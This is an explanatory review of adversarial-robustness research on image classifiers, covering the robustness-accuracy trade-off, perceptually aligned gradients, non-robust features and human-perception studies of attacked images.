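*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which each input is a list of numbers, 401 in the version used here. The first number is a strong feature, which equals the label y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The other 400 are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.15y and variance 1.

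The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 56% of the time. But the average of all 400 has a mean of 0.15y and a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely more on the weak features.

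Suppose an attacker can shift every number by 0.30. Shifting the weak features against the label changes each one's mean from 0.15y to −0.15y, so their average gives the right label in only 0.13% of cases. Each shift is less than a third of the feature's standard deviation, so it would be hard to notice on its own. The same attack lowers a strong feature from 1 to 0.70, which doesn't change its sign.

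The table gives E[ y · f(x) ] for each feature, rescaled as Ilyas and colleagues require.

| Feature | Before the attack | After a shift of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average of all 400 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The average is the most useful of the three on clean inputs and the most harmful under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. With these numbers, a classifier that misclassifies 1% of clean inputs can correctly classify at most 19% of attacked ones.

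Adversarial training changes which features are worth using. Consider a linear classifier that gives feature i the weight wᵢ. If the feature agrees with the label by mᵢ on average, it adds |wᵢ|·mᵢ to the score for the correct class, and an attacker with budget ε can subtract |wᵢ|·ε. What remains is

|wᵢ| · (mᵢ − ε)

For a weak feature, the bracket is 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, so any weight on it lowers the average score under attack. For the strong feature, it is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Training on attacked inputs therefore favours the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for a standard kind of linear classifier, with weak features slightly larger than those here. In their setting, standard training gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs but under 1% on attacked ones, while adversarial training gives 95% on both for any budget below 1.

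To fool the adversarially trained classifier, an attacker has to push the strong feature from 1 past zero, a shift more than three times as large as the one that reversed the weak features. The changed input then has the strong feature of the other class. If people can see that feature, this is the simplest form of target resemblance.

### From numbers to pictures

The toy model has no shapes or colours, so it doesn't explain why attacks on real images produce legs or stripes instead of isolated bright pixels. Part of the reason is probably that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so most of the difference between two photographs is in broad patterns such as outlines and patches of colour. Fine speckle may also help to predict the class, but it contributes so little to the image that a small perturbation can reverse it. Training against such perturbations makes the network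 rely less on speckle, so the gradient then consists mostly of broader patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds around the points μ and −μ. If Σ is the matrix of variances within each cloud, the gradient of the best standard linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ. The classifier divides by the variance, so it can depend heavily on a direction in which the classes barely differ, as long as inputs vary even less in that direction. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget replaces Σ with

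Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 )

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The added term acts as extra variance in every direction, which matters most where the original variance was small.

For example, suppose the two classes are clouds centred at (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), each with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The centres differ mainly along the first axis, but the standard classifier's gradient points along (1, 20), at 76° to the line between them. The angle falls to 49° with λ = 10 and to 22° with λ = 2, so an attacker who follows the robust classifier's gradient moves the input more directly towards the other class. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and guarantees better alignment only in the worst case over μ, so experiments are needed to tell whether deep networks behave the same way.

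### What the attacked images look like

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal. When they displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture, it looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then ran untargeted PGD with large perturbation budgets. The attacked images looked like noisy originals for standard networks, but often looked like another class for adversarially trained ones.

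The budgets they used for these pictures were mostly far larger than the ones they used in training:

| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 |

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large can alter the true class, so many of the pictures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. But attacks on the standard networks used the same budgets and still produced noise. A large budget makes it possible to draw another animal, but only the robust networks' gradients led the attacker to do so. The capsule studies did not use the same attack and budget to compare networks that differ only in their training.

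Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) extended this to targeted attacks in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They trained a network on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, then ran 500 steps of PGD towards a chosen class with a budget of 300. The larger budget hardly limits the attack. An image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so even a black image and a white one are only 388 apart. Two photographs whose values typically differ by a third of the range are about 129 apart, so the attacker could have replaced one with the other. As with the early capsule pictures, the interesting result is that the gradients led to images resembling the target class.

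They also generated new images by starting from blurry random images with roughly the colours and layout of the target class, then using PGD with a budget of 40 to raise that class's score. The network had only learned to classify, and for all 1,000 ImageNet classes it was only 45% accurate, but it still produced recognisable objects.

Attacks on adversarially trained networks don't always produce images that resemble the target class. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to separate horses from zebras with an ℓ2 budget, attacks added or removed stripes. When they used an ℓ∞ budget, the network appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and attacks did not turn zebras into plausible horses. Blue sky covers a large area and is hard to erase with a small perturbation, so it can be a robust feature of horse photographs even though it isn't part of a horse.

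The resemblance also appears without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. They trained the network on noisy images, without attacks. The noise hides patterns that are faint compared with it, so it should also discourage the network from using them.

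With an ℓ2 budget of 40 on ImageNet, targeted attacks on the smoothed network and on an adversarially trained one produced images that resembled the target class, but the same attack on a standard network did not. With noise of σ = 1.00, attacks tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 they scattered pieces of the target class around the image. Even the better images had flaws, such as several overlapping solar dishes.

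Kaur and colleagues therefore suggest that the resemblance may be a general property of robust classifiers. They judged the pictures themselves, as researchers did in most of the capsule studies, but they and the MIT group around Tsipras and Santurkar showed many randomly selected examples.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks on a standard network add anything that belongs to the target class, even if they leave no visible trace of it. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make a standard network predict that class, and changed the image's label to match. For example, a photograph of a horse might now have an invisible perturbation and the label "truck". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels.

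In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so they labeled every horse "ship". The table shows accuracy on clean test images, where guessing would give 10%.

| New labels | Attacks made on a standard network | Attacks made on a robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 5.8% |

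In the second version, a network that learned from the visible content would label clean images of horses as ships and get almost everything wrong. This is roughly what happened when the attacks came from a robust network, with the new network predicting the shifted label for 65.5% of clean test images. When the attacks came from a standard network, the new network predicted the shifted label for only 16.2% and gave the correct class much more often. The standard network's perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

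A possible objection is that the attacks also changed some visible features slightly towards the target. An analysis by Gabriel Goh, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't easily explain the result with shifted labels, because there the visible content would lead the classifier to the wrong answer.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction, building a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image. A new network that learned from these pictures by standard training reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Standard training on the original images gave 95.3% and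 0%. So changing only the training images can make a network somewhat more robust, although adversarial training did much better, at 70.9% under the same attack.

These results mean that an attacked horse that still looks like a plain horse may contain real evidence of "truck" that people can't see. They also weaken one argument from the capsule studies. CC-PGD images fooled a second SVHN network more often than PGD images did, which could mean either that they contained visible features of the target digit or that the two networks shared features that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues found that transferred attacks most often fooled the kinds of network that learned most from the relabelled images.

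### Bugs as well as features

Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are simply bugs. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on images with these perturbations did not learn to classify clean images. Such perturbations exploit a peculiarity of one network and contain nothing that generally predicts the target class.

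The two experiments are compatible. Nakkiran shows that an attack need not use real features of the target, and the relabelling experiment shows that ordinary PGD often does. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. Neither experiment measures how much of the vulnerability each cause accounts for, and that question remains open.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) provide evidence in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that standard and robust networks differ by degree. They adversarially trained networks on very small perturbations and used them to make targeted attacks on other networks. These attacks transferred much better than attacks made using standard networks. If standard networks respond to the changes that fool a slightly robust one, they probably use many of the same features, along with more fragile ones. The gradients of standard networks could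 then look like noise because the fragile features hide the others.

Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats them as useful patterns that people can't recognise, perhaps because human vision isn't sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples are caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one can disturb others. On that account, an attack could succeed through this interference without adding a real pattern of the target class.

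### Staying close to real images

Robust features explain which patterns the network stops using, but not why the remaining gradient looks like part of a real picture. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometrical explanation. Perceptually aligned gradients are gradients in which people can recognise features of a class. Researchers use the term both for a single gradient that highlights the relevant parts of an image and for repeated gradient steps that make the target class appear in the image.

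Most possible settings of an image's pixel values look like static. Real images occupy a much smaller region, which Srinivas and colleagues treat as a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. At any photograph, some small changes run along this surface, such as a slight turn of a horse's head. Others, such as added speckle, lead away from it. The gradient of a network's output f therefore has an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part at right angles to it. The off-manifold share is

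‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, the off-manifold part accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the total squared length. If training shortens only the off-manifold part, to length 1, its share falls to 1/10, or 10%.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the share of the output's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise. This follows because the effect of a very small change depends only on the gradient. A network's gradient therefore lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the network is much less sensitive to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold.

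This does not yet explain why robust training should produce such a network. The training penalises sensitivity in every direction and has no information about the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues answer with the example of a method that adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

The network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to give different answers for real horses and real trucks, so reducing it too far lowers accuracy. The network can reduce its off-manifold sensitivity with little loss of accuracy, because no training image lies in those directions. The researchers present this as an argument and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

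To test it, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several robustness methods at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. As a standard for what the gradients should look like, they used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The difference between its denoised image and the noisy one gives the direction in which the image becomes more typical of real photographs. They then measured how similar each classifier's gradient was to this direction. The methods all led through the same three regimes:

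| Regime | Sensitivity to random changes | Clean accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold | High | Mostly noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Higher on the manifold | Still high | Most like the diffusion model's |
| Excessive robustness | Low on the manifold too | Falls sharply | Less like the diffusion model's again |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible with full knowledge of how the data arise. The last regime matters for resemblance because it means that more robust training doesn't always produce better-aligned gradients. Similarly, in the toy model, an attacker with a budget above 1 can reverse the sign of even the strong feature, which leaves the classifier with nothing to use.

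The similarity measure compares how another trained network, AlexNet, responds to two pictures. Earlier research found that this measure matches human judgement well on ordinary images, but nobody rated these gradients directly. The diffusion model is also only a stand-in, because its directions describe whole images, while a classifier needs only the parts that distinguish the classes.

Srinivas and colleagues call those parts the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier highlights only the signal. They also tested networks on MNIST digits with an added letter "A" that was irrelevant to the class. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. A standard network showed the same difference, but smaller.

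Whether something counts as signal depends on the dataset. If most of the horses in a dataset stand under blue skies and most of the zebras don't, the sky predicts the class and is part of the signal. An ideal classifier for that dataset would use it, and an attack targeting "horse" might add blue sky. Aligned gradients can therefore look realistic and still highlight something that a person wouldn't use to recognise a horse.

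### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without training them on attacked images, then measured robustness. For an image x with label y, their loss is

L_CE(f(x), y) + λ · Σ over t of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second term compares the gradient of each class's score f_t with a direction g(x, t) that should make the image look more like class t. This term is smallest when the two point the same way.

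No one knows the correct direction, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. In the simplest, g points from the current image to a representative of class t: an arbitrary training image from the class, the class average, or the nearest image in a limited sample of the class. They also derived directions from a diffusion model.

They report that the resulting networks were much more robust than standard ones and often about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Their method did better than adversarial training when data were scarce and when they trained vision transformers from scratch. Adding the new term to two existing forms of adversarial training improved robustness, though only by a few per cent.

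This is good evidence that alignment and robustness support each other in practice, but it doesn't show that alignment guarantees robustness. The second term ignores the gradient's length. Suppose the correct class's score is 2 points higher than the target's. If the gradient of that difference has length 1, a straight-line estimate puts the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 2, but if the gradient points in the same direction and has length 10, the estimated distance is only 0.2.

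The simple directions may also make the network robust for another reason. If the gradient of a class's score points towards one fixed picture from every possible image, the score can depend only on the distance to that picture, and the network would work much like a classifier that compares each image with a template. A small perturbation barely changes distances to templates, so such a network might be robust whether or not its gradients mean anything to people. Ganz and colleagues enforce the directions only at training images, so their networks need not work this way, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

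### Different gradients, same answers

Gradients can also change while every prediction stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) make this point in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier usually computes a raw score z_c for each class and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ over k of exp(z_k)

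If we add the same function h(x) to every raw score, the factor exp(h(x)) cancels, so the network's probabilities, accuracy and robustness stay the same. But the gradient of each raw score changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇h. By choosing h, we could make that gradient look like noise or like part of a cat.

This affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Tsipras and colleagues, like Santurkar and colleagues in their targeted attacks, followed the gradient of the classification loss, which depends only on the probabilities, so h has no effect on it. Kaur and colleagues maximised the raw score of the target class, and found that this gave more convincing pictures than the classification loss did. The raw score can be written as

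z_t = log p(t | x) + log Σ over k of exp(z_k)

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which one the network chooses. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that raw-score gradients may be informative because a classifier can implicitly contain a model of what real images look like. If so, this term could make an image more realistic without making the target class more likely relative to the others. Some of the quality of Kaur and colleagues' pictures may therefore come from a term that plays no role in the network's choice of class.

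### A defence with convincing pictures

The history of the defence proposed in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is a reason not to treat resemblance as evidence of robustness. The network receives several versions of the same image at different resolutions, with added noise, and combines predictions from several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported high robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and showed that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class.

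One simple explanation for the pictures is the use of several resolutions. If one version of the image averages each block of 8×8 pixels, the gradient through that version is the same for all 64 pixels in a block. An attack that follows this gradient brightens or darkens each block as a whole, which favours broad shapes over speckle.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the defence independently, using attacks designed for it, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had hidden useful gradients from the standard attacks. Their attacks found small perturbations that fooled the network and that the standard attacks had missed, reducing its robust accuracy at 8/255 to far below the reported level.

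An attack that produces a recognisable target shows that adding visible features of the target class is one way to change the network's prediction. For the network to be robust, no smaller perturbation within the perturbation budget can produce the same prediction, and the image from a single attack can't establish that. The same caution applies to the capsule networks, where later attacks on the votes also succeeded more often than the original ones.

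### Putting aligned gradients to use

Aligned gradients are useful for making and editing images even when they are weak evidence of robustness. Santurkar and colleagues used them to fill in missing regions, sharpen small photographs and turn rough sketches into realistic pictures. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a classifier trained against only small perturbations, which keeps its accuracy high while making its gradients structured enough for generating images. Aligned gradients also suit counterfactual explanations, which change an image until the classifier's answer changes, to show what the answer depends on. With a standard network, the change to the image is often invisible, so it explains nothing.

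Some methods combine the classifier with a separate image generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses the gradients of a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class, and reports better images than with a standard classifier. But much of the realism comes from the diffusion model, which has learned what real photographs look like. A convincing truck from such a system is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier's features than one produced by plain PGD. Similarly, when an attack on a capsule network has to satisfy the network's decoder, the decoder can contribute to the resemblance.

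## Can small perturbations change what people see?

In most of the studies so far, the researchers who made the attacked images also judged what they looked like, but several groups have shown such images to other people. These people still see the original object when the perturbation comes from an ordinary network, although when forced to choose between classes they can favour the target class by a few percentage points. Most people name a different class when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network and the perturbation budget is large enough.

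Someone who picks one of two pictures of a vase as slightly more cat-like would still call that picture a vase, so a bias in a forced choice doesn't change the correct label.

### A bias of a few percentage points

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The perturbation budget was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps on the 0–255 scale.

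The perturbations came from an attack on six ImageNet networks at once. A perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, so it might also be more likely to affect people. The attack also had to work after random rotation, shifting and resizing, because participants would view different screens from different positions.

Three experiments used different kinds of pairs. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, across all four budgets, for how far the percentage of choices that matched the networks' predictions exceeded 50%.

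| The two versions | Participants | Percentage points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One more like the photograph's own class, one less | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| One perturbed towards a target class, one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| One perturbed towards a target class, one towards another class | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The bias grew with the budget but was already measurable at 2 steps. At that budget, participants in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. If the perturbation determined some of the choices and people guessed the rest, it determined about 4% of them. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. By the same calculation, the perturbation determined about 71% of the network's choices.

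Each experiment has a weakness that another addresses. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored perturbation in the second has exactly the same size and texture as the original, but it no longer lines up with the objects in the photograph, so one version may look more distorted than the other. In a separate test, the targeted versions did look more distorted, but this didn't explain people's choices. The third experiment gives the best evidence that the effect is specific to the target. Participants saw the same pair whether they were asked about cats or trucks, and their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the clearer or stranger picture can't explain.

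Participants also classified single attacked images and made few errors, even at 16 steps. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), by team members Elsayed and Mozer, reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly.

So perturbations made with ordinary networks can contain something about the target class that people detect without noticing it. The experiments don't show that all such perturbations do, because the ones tested were built to transfer between networks. For individual images, the bias in people also correlated only weakly with the bias in a separate network, at between 0.13 and 0.29.

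People may be responding partly to edges. In a further experiment with 396 participants and a perturbation budget of 16, Veerabadran and colleagues paired images perturbed to fool convolutional networks with images perturbed to fool vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image directly. Both perturbations targeted the same class, and people reliably chose the transformer version as looking more like that class. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

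### Mistakes after a brief glimpse

In an earlier experiment, Elsayed and colleagues used a larger budget of 32 steps and showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, to interrupt further processing of the image. The 38 participants then pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations came from an attack on ten convolutional networks, each with an added first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

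People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported the experiment again in 2023, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The upside-down version is a useful control because it keeps the amount and texture of the change but hardly affects networks. It changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

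With only two answers to choose from, a mistake doesn't show what the person saw. A cat might have looked like a dog, or the perturbation might have hidden the features that identify a cat. Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog", at a slightly larger budget of 40 steps, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only damaged the image, people should have chosen each answer equally often. They chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. This is again a bias between two answers, neither of which fits the image.

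Some of the mistakes may still happen because the perturbation hides features of the original animal. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with about 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on control images. People named the original animal in most of the attacked images, but the extra time didn't remove the difference between the two error rates. The researchers accept that the larger perturbation may have covered regions that people need to tell the two animals apart.

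### Can people guess the machine's label?

Some attacks build a pattern from scratch, rather than altering a photograph, so that a network confidently classifies it as, say, a bagel or a baseball. The researchers who made one well-known set described some of these images as unrecognisable to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given to such patterns. They also tested several kinds of perturbed image. They recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the one with 3D objects, for which they recruited 400.

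They counted a participant as agreeing with the machine if that person chose its labels more often than chance. By this count, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed in each experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label. The table shows both measures.

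| Images and answer options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: 8 to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
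| Perturbed digits: 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner: 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an added texture: 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many options. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, and anyone with exactly one counted as half. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

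The count of people is a reasonable test of whether human and machine answers are related at all, and they clearly are. Average agreement was 10%, nearly five times the chance rate. The average is a better measure of how much an image resembles the machine's class, and it shows that people usually preferred some other label. The agreement also came from a minority of images. One pattern looked like a chain-link fence, but for 21 of the 48 patterns agreement was at or below chance.

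The perturbed digits are closest to the attacks in the capsule studies. A network had misclassified each digit, and participants had to choose which other digit the network might have classified it as. They chose the network's answer 16% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. This suggests only a slight resemblance to the network's answer, even though the attack sometimes changed as many as 14% of the pixels.

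To find out how people were choosing labels, Dujmović and colleagues varied the wrong answers for ten of the patterns. One group of 100 people chose between the machine's label and three random ones. They agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, about twice the chance rate of 25%. Another 100 people chose between the machine's label and three labels selected because they shared a visible feature with the pattern, and agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, a network had classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, out of 1,000 possible labels, with over 99% confidence. The alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People could use the orange curve to reject unrelated labels, but not to identify the picture as a volcano.

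The researchers deliberately chose difficult competing labels, so 28.5% isn't a neutral estimate of agreement either. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this problem. They used the machine's second choice as the alternative and found 61.6% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with over 99% confidence in its first choice assigns little confidence to its second, so that choice may not be the hardest alternative for a person.

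The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. For the same ten classes, people who saw the most convincing pattern available for each class scored well above chance, and people who saw the least convincing one scored below it. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks. People agreed with the networks at chance level on these images, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance. Agreement was also low for patterns that fooled many networks when the competing labels were difficult. Pairs of networks agreed on these patterns more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

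Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known attacked picture of a panda, but argue that this tells us little about how people recognise objects. The perturbation may be too faint for the eye to detect, or even for the screen to display, so it never reaches the stage at which people compare the picture with what they know about gibbons. This is a fair point about very faint perturbations, but it doesn't explain why people failed on many of the patterns, whose features were easy to see. People saw those features but didn't treat them as evidence for the machine's class.

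### Robust networks change the class people name

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from four versions of ResNet50. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers ran PGD on each of these guide models to make images, then showed those images to people.

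The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern shown afterwards to interrupt visual processing. They chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers used these answers to evaluate an untargeted attack, which they call disruption modulation, and a targeted one, which they call targeted modulation.

When the guide was trained at a budget of 3 and the attack had an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed for a target class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. With the ordinary guide, attacks at the same budget hardly disrupted people's answers and didn't steer them toward the target. These figures are corrected for trials on which participants weren't paying attention.

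The ordinary and robust guide networks had the same architecture, and the attack, starting photographs and perturbation budgets were also the same. The difference in what people saw must therefore come from the networks' training. The result confirms with independent viewers what researchers had reported from looking at their own pictures of attacks on robust networks. The experiment also compared networks under the same attack, which the human study of capsule networks did not do.

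The ordinary guide's failure is compatible with the biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. They attacked several networks together and tested whether people preferred one of two nearly identical pictures. A shift of a few points in that preference needn't change which of nine animals a person names.

#### How small is a budget of 30?

An ℓ2 budget of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of each image, changes each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is about 20 steps out of 255. This is between the largest budget in the two-picture experiments and the one in the brief-exposure experiment. An attacker can instead use the same budget to shift every colour value in a patch of about 35×35 pixels by half the full range. Such a patch covers 2.4% of the picture and is large enough to hold a small face.

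Gaziv and colleagues call the budget low because random perturbations of that size don't affect what people see, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. As a further control, they blended each starting image with a random photograph of the target class until the change reached the budget. For two photographs a typical distance apart, this moves the image about 23% of the way to the other. People chose the target no more often for the blends than for the unperturbed images. Perturbations made with the robust guide are therefore much more effective at suggesting the target than blending in an example of it within the same budget.

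Disruption was much the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse. It doesn't depend on the training photographs either. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting images came from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the attack started from random noise. Noise contains no original object to compete with the target, but for some classes the results from noise were still unconvincing.

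#### Have people made a mistake?

Participants had to choose one of nine animals and couldn't answer "none of these", so the 90% disruption figure may include images that looked like no animal at all. This problem affects the targeted result less. If some people saw the target and everyone else guessed evenly among the nine labels, about 55% must have seen it to produce a rate of 60%.

Gaziv and colleagues describe the results as a weakness in human vision, with "wormholes" that lead from any image to nearby images of other classes. But if most people with enough time call a perturbed image a dog, the correct label has changed to dog and there may be no error to explain. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their perturbations small, but noted that fooling people without a time limit would require a better source of correct labels than human judgment.

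People and robust networks respond to many of the same changes, but not to the same degree. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second robust network, which had not been used to generate them. Using a guide network trained against larger perturbations didn't close this gap. At the same attack budget, perturbations from the guide trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people less than those from the guide trained at 3.

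### A ceiling on robustness benchmarks

Robustness benchmarks score a network's answer for a perturbed image against the clean image's label. If the perturbation makes people see something else, a network that gives the same answer as people is marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much this affects CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

They first asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, whose quality they varied. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it has the form

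L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Even getting that far would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

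The team estimates from its human evaluation that people are also right on only about 90% of the attacked test images, because roughly 10% no longer fit their original label. The 727 images judged invalid make up 7.3% of the test set, and a stricter rule for keeping the original label would have raised that share.

The agreement between the two estimates could be partly a coincidence. The predicted ceiling comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the largest networks tested, and it applies to one training method. The human figure comes from a few people judging images that fooled one network. But we should still expect some ceiling below 100%, because no network can both agree with people on the changed images and score 100% against the original labels. The best network's 74% is therefore better compared with about 90% than with 100%, which reduces the gap from 26 points to about 16.

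These figures also show that attacks on a very robust network at a standard budget rarely made images look like the target class. Of the images that the network got wrong under attack, only about 11% were deflected, meaning that most judges gave the network's new answer. For about 72%, the judges accepted the original label.

So even with a network this robust, an attack at 8/255 usually fooled the network without leading people to choose the same class. The larger changes in what people saw in Gaziv and colleagues' study came with a much higher limit on perturbation size.

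The ceiling probably also depends on the attacked network. As networks learn to ignore faint speckle, the attacks that still succeed should more often change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need attacks that produce only images whose original label is still correct.

### Changes that people see and networks ignore

A robust network can also fail to respond when the picture really has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example. In the notation used earlier, where O gives the label that people would assign, it is an image x' within the budget for which

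f(x') = f(x), but O(x') ≠ O(x)

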